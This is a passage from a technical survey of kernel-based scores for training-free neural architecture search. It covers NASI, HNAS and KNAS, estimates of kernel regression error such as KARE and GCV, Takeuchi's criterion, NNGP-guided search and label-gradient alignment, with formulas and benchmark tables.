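Limiting the trace makes sense because a ranking that always prefers the larger kernel would misorder the networks with the largest kernels. In NAS-Bench-1Shot1, a benchmark with three small search spaces, test error fell quickly as the trace grew, reached a minimum and then rose gradually. In the DARTS space, a limit of 100 led to a better network than limits of 10 or 200.

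### Approximating the trace with one gradient

The exact trace norm is the sum of the squared gradient lengths over every input and class, so computing it directly takes a separate gradient for each. NASI makes three substitutions. It uses the gradient of the loss on each input instead of the gradients of all the outputs, since the length of the former is at most a constant times the length of the latter. It averages these loss gradients over a batch before squaring, which can only reduce the result. And it uses one random batch instead of the whole dataset. (A later section covers estimating the trace with random vectors.)

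This leaves the squared length of the loss gradient on one batch. In the three small spaces, its linear correlation with the exact trace norm was between 0.82 and 0.91 for a batch of 64. It is also the rate at which the batch's loss falls at the very start of training. It resembles the mean entry in KNAS, except that each input's gradient is weighted by the network's current error on that input.

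### Why NASI needs neither labels nor real images

The trace norm depends only on the gradients of the outputs, so it does not require labels. The approximation uses labels through the loss, but the inequality behind it holds for any labels. Shu and colleagues computed the scores with the true labels and again with random ones, and the correlation between the two sets was close to 1.

Real images matter little to the trace because it uses only the diagonal of the kernel, K(x, x). In a very wide, fully connected network, this value depends on the input vector only through its length. If all inputs have the same length, the architecture alone determines the trace.

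Shu and colleagues prove a related theorem for inputs of bounded length. For a wide ReLU network with L layers and n₀ input values, changing the distribution of the inputs changes the kernel's average diagonal entry by less than 2L/n₀. But the average itself is at most L/n₀ under the same assumptions, so the theorem shows only that the change is small in absolute terms, while a ranking depends on relative differences.

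The experiments are more convincing. Scores on random noise correlated above 0.9 with scores on CIFAR-10 images. In the DARTS space, NASI's designs had an average test error of 2.95 per cent when the search used the true data, 2.90 with random labels and 2.97 with noise in place of images.

A design found on one dataset should therefore be about as good a choice on another, which Shu and colleagues present as a guarantee of transfer. But for the same reason, the score can't be used to tell whether one design suits a particular task better than another. The diagonal contains no information about which inputs the network treats as similar, and kernel regression uses those similarities to predict the output for a new input.

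### How the NASI search works

Like TE-NAS, NASI starts from a large network that contains all the options rather than scoring designs one by one, but it also attaches an adjustable probability to each option. In the DARTS space it samples 100 designs from these probabilities, calculates how a small change in the probabilities would alter each design's score, and averages the results. It then updates the probabilities once and selects the most likely design.

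NASI searched the DARTS space in 0.24 GPU hours, and TE-NAS took 1.2. The two versions of NASI, which set the limit ν differently, reached test errors of 2.79 and 2.90 per cent on CIFAR-10, and TE-NAS reached 2.83 per cent under the same training settings. On CIFAR-100, the better version reached 16.12 per cent and TE-NAS 17.42. When Shu and colleagues transferred the better CIFAR-10 design to ImageNet, its error was 24.3 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent for the design TE-NAS found on ImageNet itself. In this space, the size of the kernel is thus at least as useful as TE-NAS's two scores.

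### HNAS combines size with evenness

Other researchers had already scored untrained networks by their gradients without deriving the scores from the kernel. The simplest of these scores is the length of the average loss gradient. SNIP and GraSP come from work on pruning, the removal of unneeded weights, and also involve the weights themselves. Shu, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search*, relate all three to

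M = √(trace norm / m)

For the loss gradient, the argument takes three steps. The length of an average is at most the average length. Each loss gradient is at most a constant β times as long as the corresponding output gradient. And an average is at most the root of the average square. So the score is at most βM. Similar arguments bound SNIP and GraSP by larger multiples of M, and show that

mean entry ≤ Frobenius norm / m ≤ trace norm / m

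which in the toy model reads 1.5 ≤ 1.58 ≤ 2.

Upper bounds like these don't guarantee that two scores rank designs alike, since a score can be far below its bound for some designs and close to it for others. The multiple for SNIP also grows with the number of parameters, which differs between designs. In practice, though, the scores agree closely. On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, M had Spearman correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with the KNAS score, and 0.98 and 0.97 with the loss gradient. Its correlations with GraSP were lower, at 0.57 and 0.89. Good results from several of these scores therefore provide little independent confirmation.

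The 2022 paper also derives a bound on test error:

test loss ≤ training loss + O(κ/M)

The derivation starts from a standard theorem, which limits the gap between training and test loss by how well the functions that training can reach could fit random labels. For a linearised network, this depends on the length of the gradients and on how far the parameters must move to fit the labels. Shu and colleagues replace the actual labels with the worst possible ones, which leaves a term proportional to

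κ √(m λ_min) / M

Finally, they assume that λ_min is at most 1 and drop it.

That last step makes a large kernel appear to be an advantage. Before it, the term does not depend on the kernel's size, because multiplying the whole kernel by 100 multiplies both √λ_min and M by 10. The bound is also too large to be informative about actual test error. The term is at least √(mκ), which is 80 for 64 inputs and a condition number of 100, while the theorem assumes a loss of at most 1. The derivation does, however, give a reason to consider κ and M together.

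The resulting method, hybrid NAS or HNAS, looks for the design that minimises

κ/M + μ (M² − ν)²

This score rewards evenness and size but penalises any departure from a target size ν. HNAS chooses μ and ν by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. On NAS-Bench-201 it tries 20 pairs of settings. For each pair it scores 2,000 random designs, takes the highest-scoring one and looks up its validation accuracy after 12 passes of training. It then selects the most accurate of these 20 designs.

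On CIFAR-10, M alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with test accuracy in NAS-Bench-201 and a correlation with the wrong sign in NAS-Bench-101. In NAS-Bench-201, adding the target size raised the correlation to only 0.55, adding the condition number instead raised it to 0.66, and adding both raised it to 0.70. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tuned μ and ν over hundreds of rounds to get them, but the condition number clearly adds information that size does not.

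### Accuracy and cost

The table gives test accuracies on NAS-Bench-201 in per cent. The KNAS search times are for CIFAR-10, and its searches on the other two datasets took about two and five times as long. Xu and colleagues ran KNAS on a faster graphics card than the one used for the NASI and HNAS search times.

| | Finalists trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 | Search cost (GPU seconds) |
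|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | – | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 | none |
| KNAS | 20 | 93.38 | 70.78 | 44.63 | 4,400 |
| KNAS | 40 | 93.43 | 71.05 | 45.05 | 8,800 |
| NASI, shorter search | 0 | 93.08 | 69.51 | 40.87 | 30 |
| NASI, longer search | 0 | 93.55 | 71.20 | 44.84 | 120 |
| κ/M alone | 0 | 93.50 | 69.78 | 43.73 | not reported |
| HNAS with M | 20 | 94.07 | 72.30 | 45.93 | 3,006 |

The NASI and HNAS papers list lower accuracies for KNAS than Xu and colleagues report, most strikingly 34.11 per cent on ImageNet-16-120.

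In the KNAS comparison, random search reached 93.63 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 71.28 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 44.88 per cent on ImageNet-16-120. KNAS with 40 finalists was slightly less accurate than random search on the first two and slightly more accurate on the third, and it needed far less computation. NASI's longer search took two minutes, trained no networks and did about as well as KNAS. This is the best result here for kernel size as a training-free score, but the architecture NASI chose was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the plain ResNet.

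HNAS is the only method in the table that beats the ResNet on all three datasets, but its advantage depends on briefly training a small group of designs shortlisted by the kernel scores and then picking among them. When Shu and colleagues removed this training step and ranked designs by κ/M alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell below the ResNet's. With the training step, several measures worked about equally well, and the KNAS score did slightly better than M, reaching 94.19, 72.94 and 46.31 per cent on the three datasets.

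### Multiplying the output by a constant

All three measures of size, unlike the condition number, depend on the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by 10, every gradient becomes 10 times as long and every kernel entry 100 times as large. The mean entry, the Frobenius norm and the trace norm therefore all rise 100-fold, though the architecture is essentially the same.

Changing the learning rate η can offset a change in the size of the kernel. How fast an error shrinks depends only on the product ηλᵢ, so if every eigenvalue λᵢ becomes 100 times larger, dividing η by 100 restores the original behaviour, apart from the larger starting outputs. If each design trained at its own best learning rate, we could not predict its training speed from the size of its kernel.

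But the benchmarks train every design at the same learning rate, so a network with a larger kernel does learn faster, unless the kernel is so large that training becomes unstable. Shu and colleagues rely on this explicitly in NASI, where they treat the learning rate η as a constant shared by all candidates. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the score a prediction about one training procedure as well as about the architecture.

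An example from the HNAS paper shows how much the size of the kernel depends on how the weights are scaled. It compares two linear networks, each with three 16-by-16 weight matrices. The wide network applies the matrices side by side and adds the results, while the deep one applies them in sequence. With standard Gaussian weights and suitably normalised inputs, the kernel is 48 times the identity matrix for the wide network and, on average, 12,288 times the identity for the deep one. A score based on size would therefore rank the deep network far higher. But if each matrix is divided by √16, as is usual, both factors become 3 and the networks score the same. Scaling may also contribute to the gap in the DARTS space, where M was 131 for the deepest cell and between 27 and 36 for the widest cell and five well-known ones.

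Batch normalisation, which NAS-Bench-201 designs use to rescale the signals between layers, also complicates this ranking. Doubling the initial weights of a layer just before such a step leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradients for those weights, so their contribution to the trace norm falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The three methods differ in how far they correct for scale. KNAS does not correct for it. NASI's theory assumes the 1/√width scaling. NASI also sets the limit ν to the average score of sampled designs, which cancels any factor that all designs share, but not one that affects some designs more than others. HNAS tunes its target size on validation accuracy and includes the condition number, but multiplying the output by a constant greater than 1 still lowers κ/M.

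The method used to draw the initial weights affects how well M predicts test accuracy. Shu and colleagues computed M for the same NAS-Bench-201 designs with three standard methods. The Spearman correlation between M and test accuracy was 0.54 for one method and about 0.46 for the other two.

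## Predicting test error from the kernel and the labels

The condition number and size of a kernel don't depend on the labels, so neither can show whether a network suits a particular task. Using the labels as well, we can go beyond ranking and estimate the test error of kernel regression from the training set alone. These estimates are accurate for the kernels of real vision networks, but the error of kernel regression is not the same quantity as the error of the trained network.

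### What N examples can teach a kernel

Kernel ridge regression is kernel regression with a penalty on large parameter changes. If the outputs start at zero, it minimises the mean squared error on the N training inputs plus δ times the squared length of the parameter change. The constant δ is the ridge. The prediction for an input x is

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) aⱼ, with a = (K/N + δI)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. As δ shrinks to zero, this becomes the exact-fitting regression that describes a fully trained linearised network. With a positive ridge, the regression fits only the share

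(λᵢ/N) / (λᵢ/N + δ)

of the labels along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. In the toy model, where the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and N is 2, a ridge of 0.5 means fitting 75 per cent of the pattern (1, 1) and 50 per cent of the pattern (1, −1). This is rather like stopping training early, which also leaves the slow patterns partly unlearned.

Fitting the training labels is not the same as learning the function that produced them. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, worked out how much of that function the regression recovers. They divide the target into components, which are the kernel's eigenvectors extended from one training set to the whole distribution of inputs. Each component has an eigenvalue dₖ. Averaged over random training sets, the regression recovers approximately the share

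dₖ / (dₖ + s)

of component k, where s is a number they call the signal capture threshold. If s is 0.1, the regression recovers 91 per cent of a component with eigenvalue 1 and only 9 per cent of one with eigenvalue 0.01.

The threshold depends on the ridge, the kernel and the number of examples. It is the solution of an equation that one can write as

Σₖ dₖ / (dₖ + s) = N (1 − δ/s)

The left side counts the components that the regression recovers, with partly recovered ones counted as fractions. As the ridge shrinks to zero, the right side approaches N, so N examples let the regression recover the equivalent of N components of the target, mostly those with the largest eigenvalues. A positive ridge reduces this total by δ/s but makes the prediction less sensitive to random variation in the sample.

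The expected test error is then approximately

s′ × ( Σₖ vₖ² (s / (dₖ + s))² + σ² )

where vₖ is the amount of the target in component k and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The factor s′ is the rate at which s grows with δ. It is never below 1 and accounts for the variation of the prediction from one training set to another. The labels enter through vₖ. Two tasks on the same images have the same eigenvalues and the same threshold, but the error is lower on the task whose target lies mainly in components with eigenvalues well above s.

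### Estimating the error from the training set

For real images, nobody knows the eigenvalues dₖ or the amounts vₖ. Jacot and colleagues avoid both by comparing test error with training error. They show that the expected training error is approximately (δ/s)² times the expected test error, whatever the target is. One can also estimate the threshold from the kernel matrix, because 1/s is close to (1/N) Tr (K/N + δI)⁻¹, where Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Together these give the Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator, or KARE:

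KARE = [ (1/N) yᵀ (K/N + δI)⁻² y ] / [ (1/N) Tr (K/N + δI)⁻¹ ]²

This is the same quantity as generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978:

GCV = training error / [ (1/N) Σᵢ δ / (δ + λᵢ/N) ]²

To see this, start with the errors on the training inputs. The regression predicts (K/N)(K/N + δI)⁻¹ y there, and subtracting this from y leaves δ (K/N + δI)⁻¹ y. The mean squared training error is therefore

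(δ²/N) yᵀ (K/N + δI)⁻² y

which is δ² times the numerator of KARE. The sum in the denominator of GCV is δ Tr (K/N + δI)⁻¹, so that denominator is δ² times KARE's. The two factors of δ² cancel.

In the toy model, again with a ridge of 0.5, the matrix K/N + δI has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and its inverse has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1. The denominator of KARE is the square of the inverse's average eigenvalue, 0.75² = 0.5625. Labels (1, 1) lie along the first eigenvector, so the numerator is 0.5² = 0.25 and the estimate is 0.44. Labels (1, −1) lie along the second, so the numerator is 1 and the estimate is 1.78. The condition number of K is 3 in both cases.

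We can check these figures by leaving out one example at a time. If the model trains on the first input alone, with the same total penalty, it predicts a third of the first label for the second input. The squared error is (1 − 1/3)² = 0.44 if the second label is the same and (1 + 1/3)² = 1.78 if it is the opposite. In general, the leave-one-out error and GCV differ slightly, because GCV replaces a separate correction for each example with one average correction. Two points can only illustrate the formula, which needs many examples to estimate test error accurately.

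The GCV formula is still useful when a network fits its training set perfectly and so has zero training error. As the ridge shrinks, the training error and the denominator of GCV shrink together, and their ratio approaches a finite value. In the toy model, this value is 0.25 for equal labels and 2.25 for opposite ones.

The estimate is also sensible for random labels. If each label is 1 or −1 at random, no method can have an expected squared error below 1, the error from predicting zero everywhere. KARE's average over such labels is at least 1 for any kernel, and it is 1.11 in the toy model. KARE also avoids the problem of scale that affects measures of kernel size, if the ridge is scaled in proportion to the kernel. Multiplying both by 100 leaves the estimate unchanged.

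### Small ridges and small samples

Jacot and colleagues tested KARE on 2,000 handwritten digits (sevens against nines) and on 1,000 simulated events from particle physics. With three classical kernels that depend on the distance between inputs, KARE followed the test error closely over a wide range of ridges and kernel widths. With only 200 digits, it still identified the settings with the lowest test error, as did ordinary cross-validation with four splits. Choosing settings by a common alternative, the likelihood of the labels under the kernel, led to ridges that were too large.

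Their proofs treat the data as Gaussian, and the error bounds become useless as the ridge approaches zero at a fixed sample size. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022), a study of low-dimensional data, found that KARE's predictions themselves also break down for small ridges, though they hold for large ones. The ridge below which they failed shrank as the training set grew. This matters for neural networks because training a linearised network to convergence corresponds to a ridge of zero. A related theory, in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), remained accurate in simulations without a ridge, but it requires all the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

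*On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) objects to predicting test error by scaling up the training error. The scaling factor and the training error depend on the same random sample, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages by their covariance. This is correct, but Jacot and colleagues claim only an approximation, and the covariance is small if the scaling factor hardly varies between training sets. Their bounds show that it hardly varies for large samples and moderate ridges. The objection therefore matters most for small samples and very small ridges, where there was already reason to distrust the estimate.

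### Tests on the kernels of real vision networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested the estimate on empirical NTKs in *More Than a Toy*. They computed kernels on five image collections for residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, some with random initial weights and some pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained networks had new, random output layers, so the researchers could approximate the full kernel by the kernel of a single output, which reduces the matrix from kN-by-kN to N-by-N for k classes. They then ran kernel ridge regression for many training-set sizes and ridges, and compared the measured test error with estimates from the training data.

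More than 90 per cent of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the actual squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The estimates were nearly perfect when the ridge was large relative to 1/N and slightly off when it was small.

Two simpler estimates did much worse. One uses the eigenvalues but not the labels, and assumes the target has no preferred direction. The other uses the length of the fitted parameter vector divided by √N, a quantity that appears in many theoretical bounds on test error. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the actual test error across training-set sizes and ridges.

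| | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The estimate from length rose throughout as the test error fell, because the fitted vector grew faster than √N as training images were added. Wei and colleagues tuned the two free settings of the estimate from eigenvalues on the actual test errors, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still failed almost completely on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

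GCV also predicted fairly well how quickly test error would fall with more data. With the best ridge for each sample size N, the test error on CIFAR-100 fell in proportion to N^(−0.124), and GCV gave the same exponent. On CIFAR-10 the measured exponent was −0.162 and GCV gave −0.182. The estimate from eigenvalues predicted too slow a fall in every case.

### Why pretrained kernels do better

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained kernels fall more slowly than those of untrained ones. On its own, this should make the test error fall more slowly too, but the pretrained kernels do better because their leading components match the labels much more closely.

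To separate the two effects, suppose that the ith eigenvalue falls as i^(−1−p) and that the squared coefficients of the target, written as a linear function of the network's gradients, change as i^(−q). The part of the target in component i is then proportional to i^(−1−p−q). If the network learns roughly the first N components from N examples, the remaining error is the sum over the later components, which is proportional to N^(−(p+q)).

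For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, pretraining lowered p from 0.482 to 0.257 but raised q from −0.466 to −0.128. The predicted rate p + q rose from 0.016 to 0.128, close to the actual rates of 0.014 and 0.124. At the actual rates, ten times as many images would reduce the squared error by about 3 per cent with the untrained kernel and 25 per cent with the pretrained one. The same pattern held for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, although the overall gain was small on the latter.

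A slower fall in the eigenvalues generally means a lower condition number, κ, so a search that minimises κ would probably also have selected the pretrained kernels. That choice would have been correct, but on this analysis the more even eigenvalues were a disadvantage, which better alignment overcame. The next section covers another way to use alignment, which is to measure directly how well the gradients match the labels, usually after some training.

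These results are strong evidence that the labels matter, but they don't test architecture ranking. Each correlation in the table is for a single network across different amounts of data and different ridges. A prediction error of a few hundredths is small compared with the variation across those settings, but may be too large to separate the good designs in a search space.

### Learning curves from raw data statistics

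A learning curve shows how test error falls as the training set grows. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predict these curves without building a kernel matrix. Their method applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network is one of these kernels.

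They first find the directions in which the raw data vary most, and the variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on along them. They then expand the kernel in powers of the inner product of its two inputs, which gives a coefficient c for each power. Their central approximation is that the kernel's components are Hermite polynomials, which are ordinary powers and products adjusted so that they are uncorrelated for Gaussian data. For example, x² − 1 takes the place of x². The eigenvalue of a polynomial with power α₁ in the first direction, α₂ in the second and so on is approximately

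c × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

where c is the coefficient for the total power.

Suppose the data have variance 0.1 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second, and every coefficient is 1. The eigenvalue is then 0.1 for x₁, 0.01 for the square of x₁, 0.005 for x₂ and 0.0005 for the product of x₁ and x₂. The kernel can therefore learn a quadratic function of x₁ from fewer examples than it needs to learn a linear function of x₂.

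The last step is to estimate from labelled data how much of the target lies in each polynomial and put the results into the standard equations for test error. The predicted curves matched those of actual kernel regression on ImageNet, street-view house numbers and a large set of images like those in CIFAR-10. Karkada and colleagues also proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases.

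They identify three conditions for the method to work. The kernel must be wide compared with the spread of the data, so that higher powers matter progressively less. For kernels with a kink, including the NTK of ReLU networks, the data must also vary in many directions. Finally, the data must be roughly Gaussian. Complex photographs are closer to Gaussian than simple digits or tables of measurements, so the predictions were worse on the simpler datasets.

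The method has limited use for comparing architectures because the standard search benchmarks consist of convolutional networks, whose kernels depend on which pixels are neighbours and so are not rotation-invariant. Karkada and colleagues also went beyond fixed kernels by training fully connected networks under conditions that produce feature learning. These networks still learned the polynomials in the order of their predicted eigenvalues, but the time each polynomial took was roughly proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, rather than one over the eigenvalue as with a fixed kernel. A component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100.

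### Takeuchi's criterion for trained networks

Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, uses the trained network itself to estimate its generalisation gap, the difference between its test loss and its training loss. For n examples, the estimated gap is

Tr (H⁻¹ C) / n

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its curvature, and C is the average outer product of the individual examples' loss gradients with themselves. With a single parameter this is C/(nH). The gap is large if the examples pull the parameter in different directions and the loss is too flat to hold it in place, because another sample would then have led to a different value.

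The derivation requires a single best setting of the parameters, but neural networks generally have many. For instance, exchanging two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* that very wide networks approximately satisfy the requirement, since they stay close to their linearised versions and training has a unique end point. This argument is incomplete, because the estimate of H has zero eigenvalues, and therefore no inverse, if a network has more parameters than the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes.

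A simpler ratio, Tr(C)/Tr(F), avoids the inverse and is used for larger networks. Each trace is the average squared length of the loss gradient, computed with the true labels for C and with labels sampled from the network's predictions for F.

They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets. Within each combination of architecture and dataset, the networks differed in training settings such as the learning rate. The table gives Spearman's rho between the ratio and the actual gap for some combinations. TinyMNIST is a version of the handwritten digits with smaller images.

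| | Parameters per training example | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Two layers, TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The ratio tracked the gap well in networks with many more parameters than examples, but correlated negatively with it in the smallest ones. The simplification explains part of this failure. Using the full matrices changed the correlation from −0.46 to 0.53 for the two-layer network, but it stayed at −0.62 for the three-layer network, so the criterion itself failed there.

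Parameters per example is only a rough guide to how closely a network follows its kernel. A three-layer linear network with shortcut connections had only 0.02 parameters per example but a correlation of 0.93. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring the change in the kernel to future work. They also trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation (random changes to the training images), both of which are common in practice.

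The criterion has further drawbacks as a way of choosing architectures. It needs at least a partly trained network, and the researchers computed it on validation data, which could be used to measure the loss directly. They suggest using it to stop unpromising training runs early. In their one experiment of this kind, selecting by the criterion kept the best candidate setting, whereas selecting by validation loss kept the third best.

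### Scoring designs by a kernel's accuracy

Wei et al. and Naganuma et al. kept the architecture fixed within each comparison. Park, Lee et al. (2020) compared different architectures in *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*. They ran regression with a kernel from each untrained architecture and measured the regression's accuracy on held-out images, without using an error formula.

They used the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel instead of the NTK. The NNGP kernel is the inner product of the features that two inputs produce in the last hidden layer, averaged over random initial weights. These features are also the gradient of the output with respect to the last layer's weights, so the NNGP kernel is the last layer's part of the NTK, up to a constant. The NNGP kernel takes less computation than the full NTK because it needs no gradients.

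For each design, the program draws random weights, passes up to 8,000 training images and a set of validation images through the network, and computes the inner products of their features. It repeats this for up to 32 draws and averages the results. It then runs kernel ridge regression with 20 ridge values and takes the highest validation accuracy as the score.

Park and colleagues scored all 423,000 designs in NAS-Bench-101. The score could match or beat the Kendall's tau obtained by training for 4 or 12 passes through the data, while using about a tenth of the computation. It correlated very weakly with the number of parameters, so it was not just measuring network size.

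On a sample of 1,000 designs, with 100 training images, the empirical NTK had a tau of 0.315, compared with 0.336 for the NNGP kernel. The difference is about the size of the sampling error in either figure, so it does not establish that the NNGP kernel is better, but the NTK required more computation for no visible benefit. Averaging over more random draws improved the NNGP ranking, while the NTK did best with a single draw.

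The NNGP score was better at rejecting poor designs than at finding the best ones. It was often more reliable than 12 passes of training for deciding whether a design was above the median, but less reliable for identifying the top 20 per cent. It also ranked designs with few or no residual connections too low, because these start slowly but improve a lot with long training. Park and colleagues then drew 10,000 designs from a space of mobile networks for ImageNet, where most designs are good. They fully trained the ten with the highest scores, and the best of these did worse than the best of ten random designs.

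They therefore suggest using the score to shrink a search space before training anything. In NAS-Bench-101, they kept the top 30 per cent of designs, trained those for 12 or 36 epochs, and found networks as good as those from a search of the full set. Keeping only the top 10 per cent worked about as poorly as keeping a random 10 per cent.

One result in an appendix is harder to explain. In the main experiments, the batch normalisation layers stayed close to their default settings and so did little normalising. When Park and colleagues set these layers from the data, the kernels became more accurate on average, but tau fell to about 0.1, meaning that they were much worse at predicting how well the trained networks would perform.

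### From the kernel's error to the network's

KARE, GCV and the learning-curve method all predict the error of regression with a fixed kernel. Their predictions also apply to a trained network if its kernel barely changes during training. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that, with the losses classifiers normally use, even wide networks stay close to their initial kernel only under certain conditions. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that the best trained networks consistently and substantially outperform the kernels of their random initial weights.

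The kernels' errors could still rank the designs correctly if training lowered every design's error by the same amount relative to its kernel. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network brought its classification error 1.4 percentage points below its kernel's for one combination of network and dataset, and 6 points below for another. If the gap also varies that much between designs on a single dataset, ranking the networks by their kernels' exact errors could still put them in the wrong order.

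## Measuring the kernel after some training

TE-NAS and KNAS score a design by its initial kernel. If training changes the kernel greatly, the initial one may be a poor guide to the finished network. Mok, Na and colleagues argue that the kernel does change this much in the kinds of networks that architecture searches consider (*Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, 2022). They propose training each design for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then measuring how well its kernel matches the labels.

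### The initial scores in other search spaces

Mok and colleagues tested the Frobenius norm, the mean entry and the condition number of the initial kernel on 1,000 random designs from each of several search spaces. They reproduced the TE-NAS and KNAS papers' reported correlations on NAS-Bench-201, but found much weaker correlations in the other search spaces.

The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and final test accuracy. The sign is reversed for the condition number, so a positive value always means the score correlates with accuracy in the intended direction. The last four rows are search spaces from the NDS collection, named after the search methods that introduced them.

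| | Frobenius norm | Mean entry | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | −0.022 | −0.023 | 0.094 |
| DARTS | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.145 |
| ENAS | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.162 |
| NASNet | −0.073 | −0.075 | 0.146 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.013 |

The best of these results, a tau of 0.234, means ranking about 62 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 1,000 designs, chance typically produces a tau of about 0.02 in either direction. The two measures of size therefore have no detectable relation to accuracy on NAS-Bench-101, and a slightly negative one in the NASNet space. Shu and colleagues also found a correlation with the wrong sign on NAS-Bench-101 for their own measure of size.

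The results also depend on how the program handles batch normalisation. In training mode, each normalisation layer rescales its signals using the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses averages stored during earlier training. An untrained network has only default values for these averages, so the layer does almost nothing. On NAS-Bench-201, the condition number generally ranked designs better in evaluation mode, while the two measures of size did better in training mode. Mok and colleagues tried both modes and reported the higher correlation in their main comparison. This favours the scores, because someone searching a new space would not know which mode to use.

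How the initial weights are drawn also matters. The standard Xavier and Kaiming methods adjust the spread of the weights to the size of each layer. With plain Gaussian weights, the correlations for the Frobenius norm and the mean entry on NAS-Bench-201 fell almost to zero, while the condition number mostly kept its correlation. This surprised Mok and colleagues, because the theory assumes Gaussian weights. But the theory also divides each layer by √width, which ordinary code does not do, so the drop is probably another case of the scale problem that affects all measures of size.

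A search has to choose among good designs, so the researchers also divided NAS-Bench-201 into ten equal groups by accuracy and computed the correlations within each group, using 20 random samples of 100 designs per group. In most groups, the correlation varied widely from sample to sample. Some of this variation is unavoidable because, with 100 designs, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.07 even for a score unrelated to accuracy. Designs in the same group also differ little in accuracy, so their order by accuracy is partly noise from training. Even so, a search that has narrowed its candidates to good designs can't rely on these scores to find the best of them.

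### How far the kernel moves

To explain these failures, Mok and colleagues followed the kernels of five random NAS-Bench-201 designs through training on each of the three datasets. They compared the initial kernel K₀ with the kernel Kₜ after t epochs, using the correlation between their entries and the relative difference, ‖Kₜ − K₀‖/‖K₀‖. If every entry of the kernel doubled, both measures would equal 1, so the correlation shows whether the kernel's pattern has changed and not only its size.

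The correlation fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then began to level off, and the fall was more pronounced on the harder datasets. The relative difference rose quickly at first and levelled off around the middle of training. These networks are therefore far from the regime in which the kernel stands still. (A later section covers how long kernels keep improving.)

However, the evidence on the size of the change is thin. Each kernel came from a single image, so it compared the gradients of the network's different outputs on that image. It did not measure changes in the similarity between different images, which kernel regression uses to make predictions. A change in the kernel also may not affect the ranking of designs if all their kernels change in much the same way.

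### Label-gradient alignment

Mok and colleagues therefore looked for a score that depends on whether the kernel has changed in a useful direction. They start with a bound on the test error of kernel regression. Let g be the function to be learned, with values 1 and −1 for two classes. With high probability, for m training examples,

test error ≤ training error + O( √( ‖g‖²_K × average K(x, x) / m ) )

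Here ‖g‖_K is the length of the smallest parameter change with which the linearised network could produce g, starting from an output of zero. In terms of the kernel's eigenvectors it is

‖g‖²_K = Σₖ gₖ² / λₖ

where gₖ is the amount of the target along eigenvector k. The sum is small if the target lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and even a small component along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue can make it very large.

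Computing this sum requires all the eigenvalues, and the smallest ones, which matter most, are the hardest to estimate. The researchers replace it with a sum that multiplies by the eigenvalues instead of dividing by them:

α = Σₖ λₖ gₖ²

The two sums are related by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

( Σₖ gₖ² )² ≤ α × ‖g‖²_K

The left side depends only on the target. If ‖g‖²_K is small, α must therefore be large. On a set of images with labels yᵢ, the corresponding score is

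yᵀ K y = Σᵢⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

which is label-gradient alignment in its simplest form. Each pair of images with the same label adds its kernel value to the score, and each pair with different labels subtracts it. In the toy model, the score is 6 for labels (1, 1) and 2 for labels (1, −1).

The score also measures training speed. If the outputs start at zero, the squared loss initially falls at the rate yᵀKy. Unlike the condition number, the score measures speed on the actual labels.

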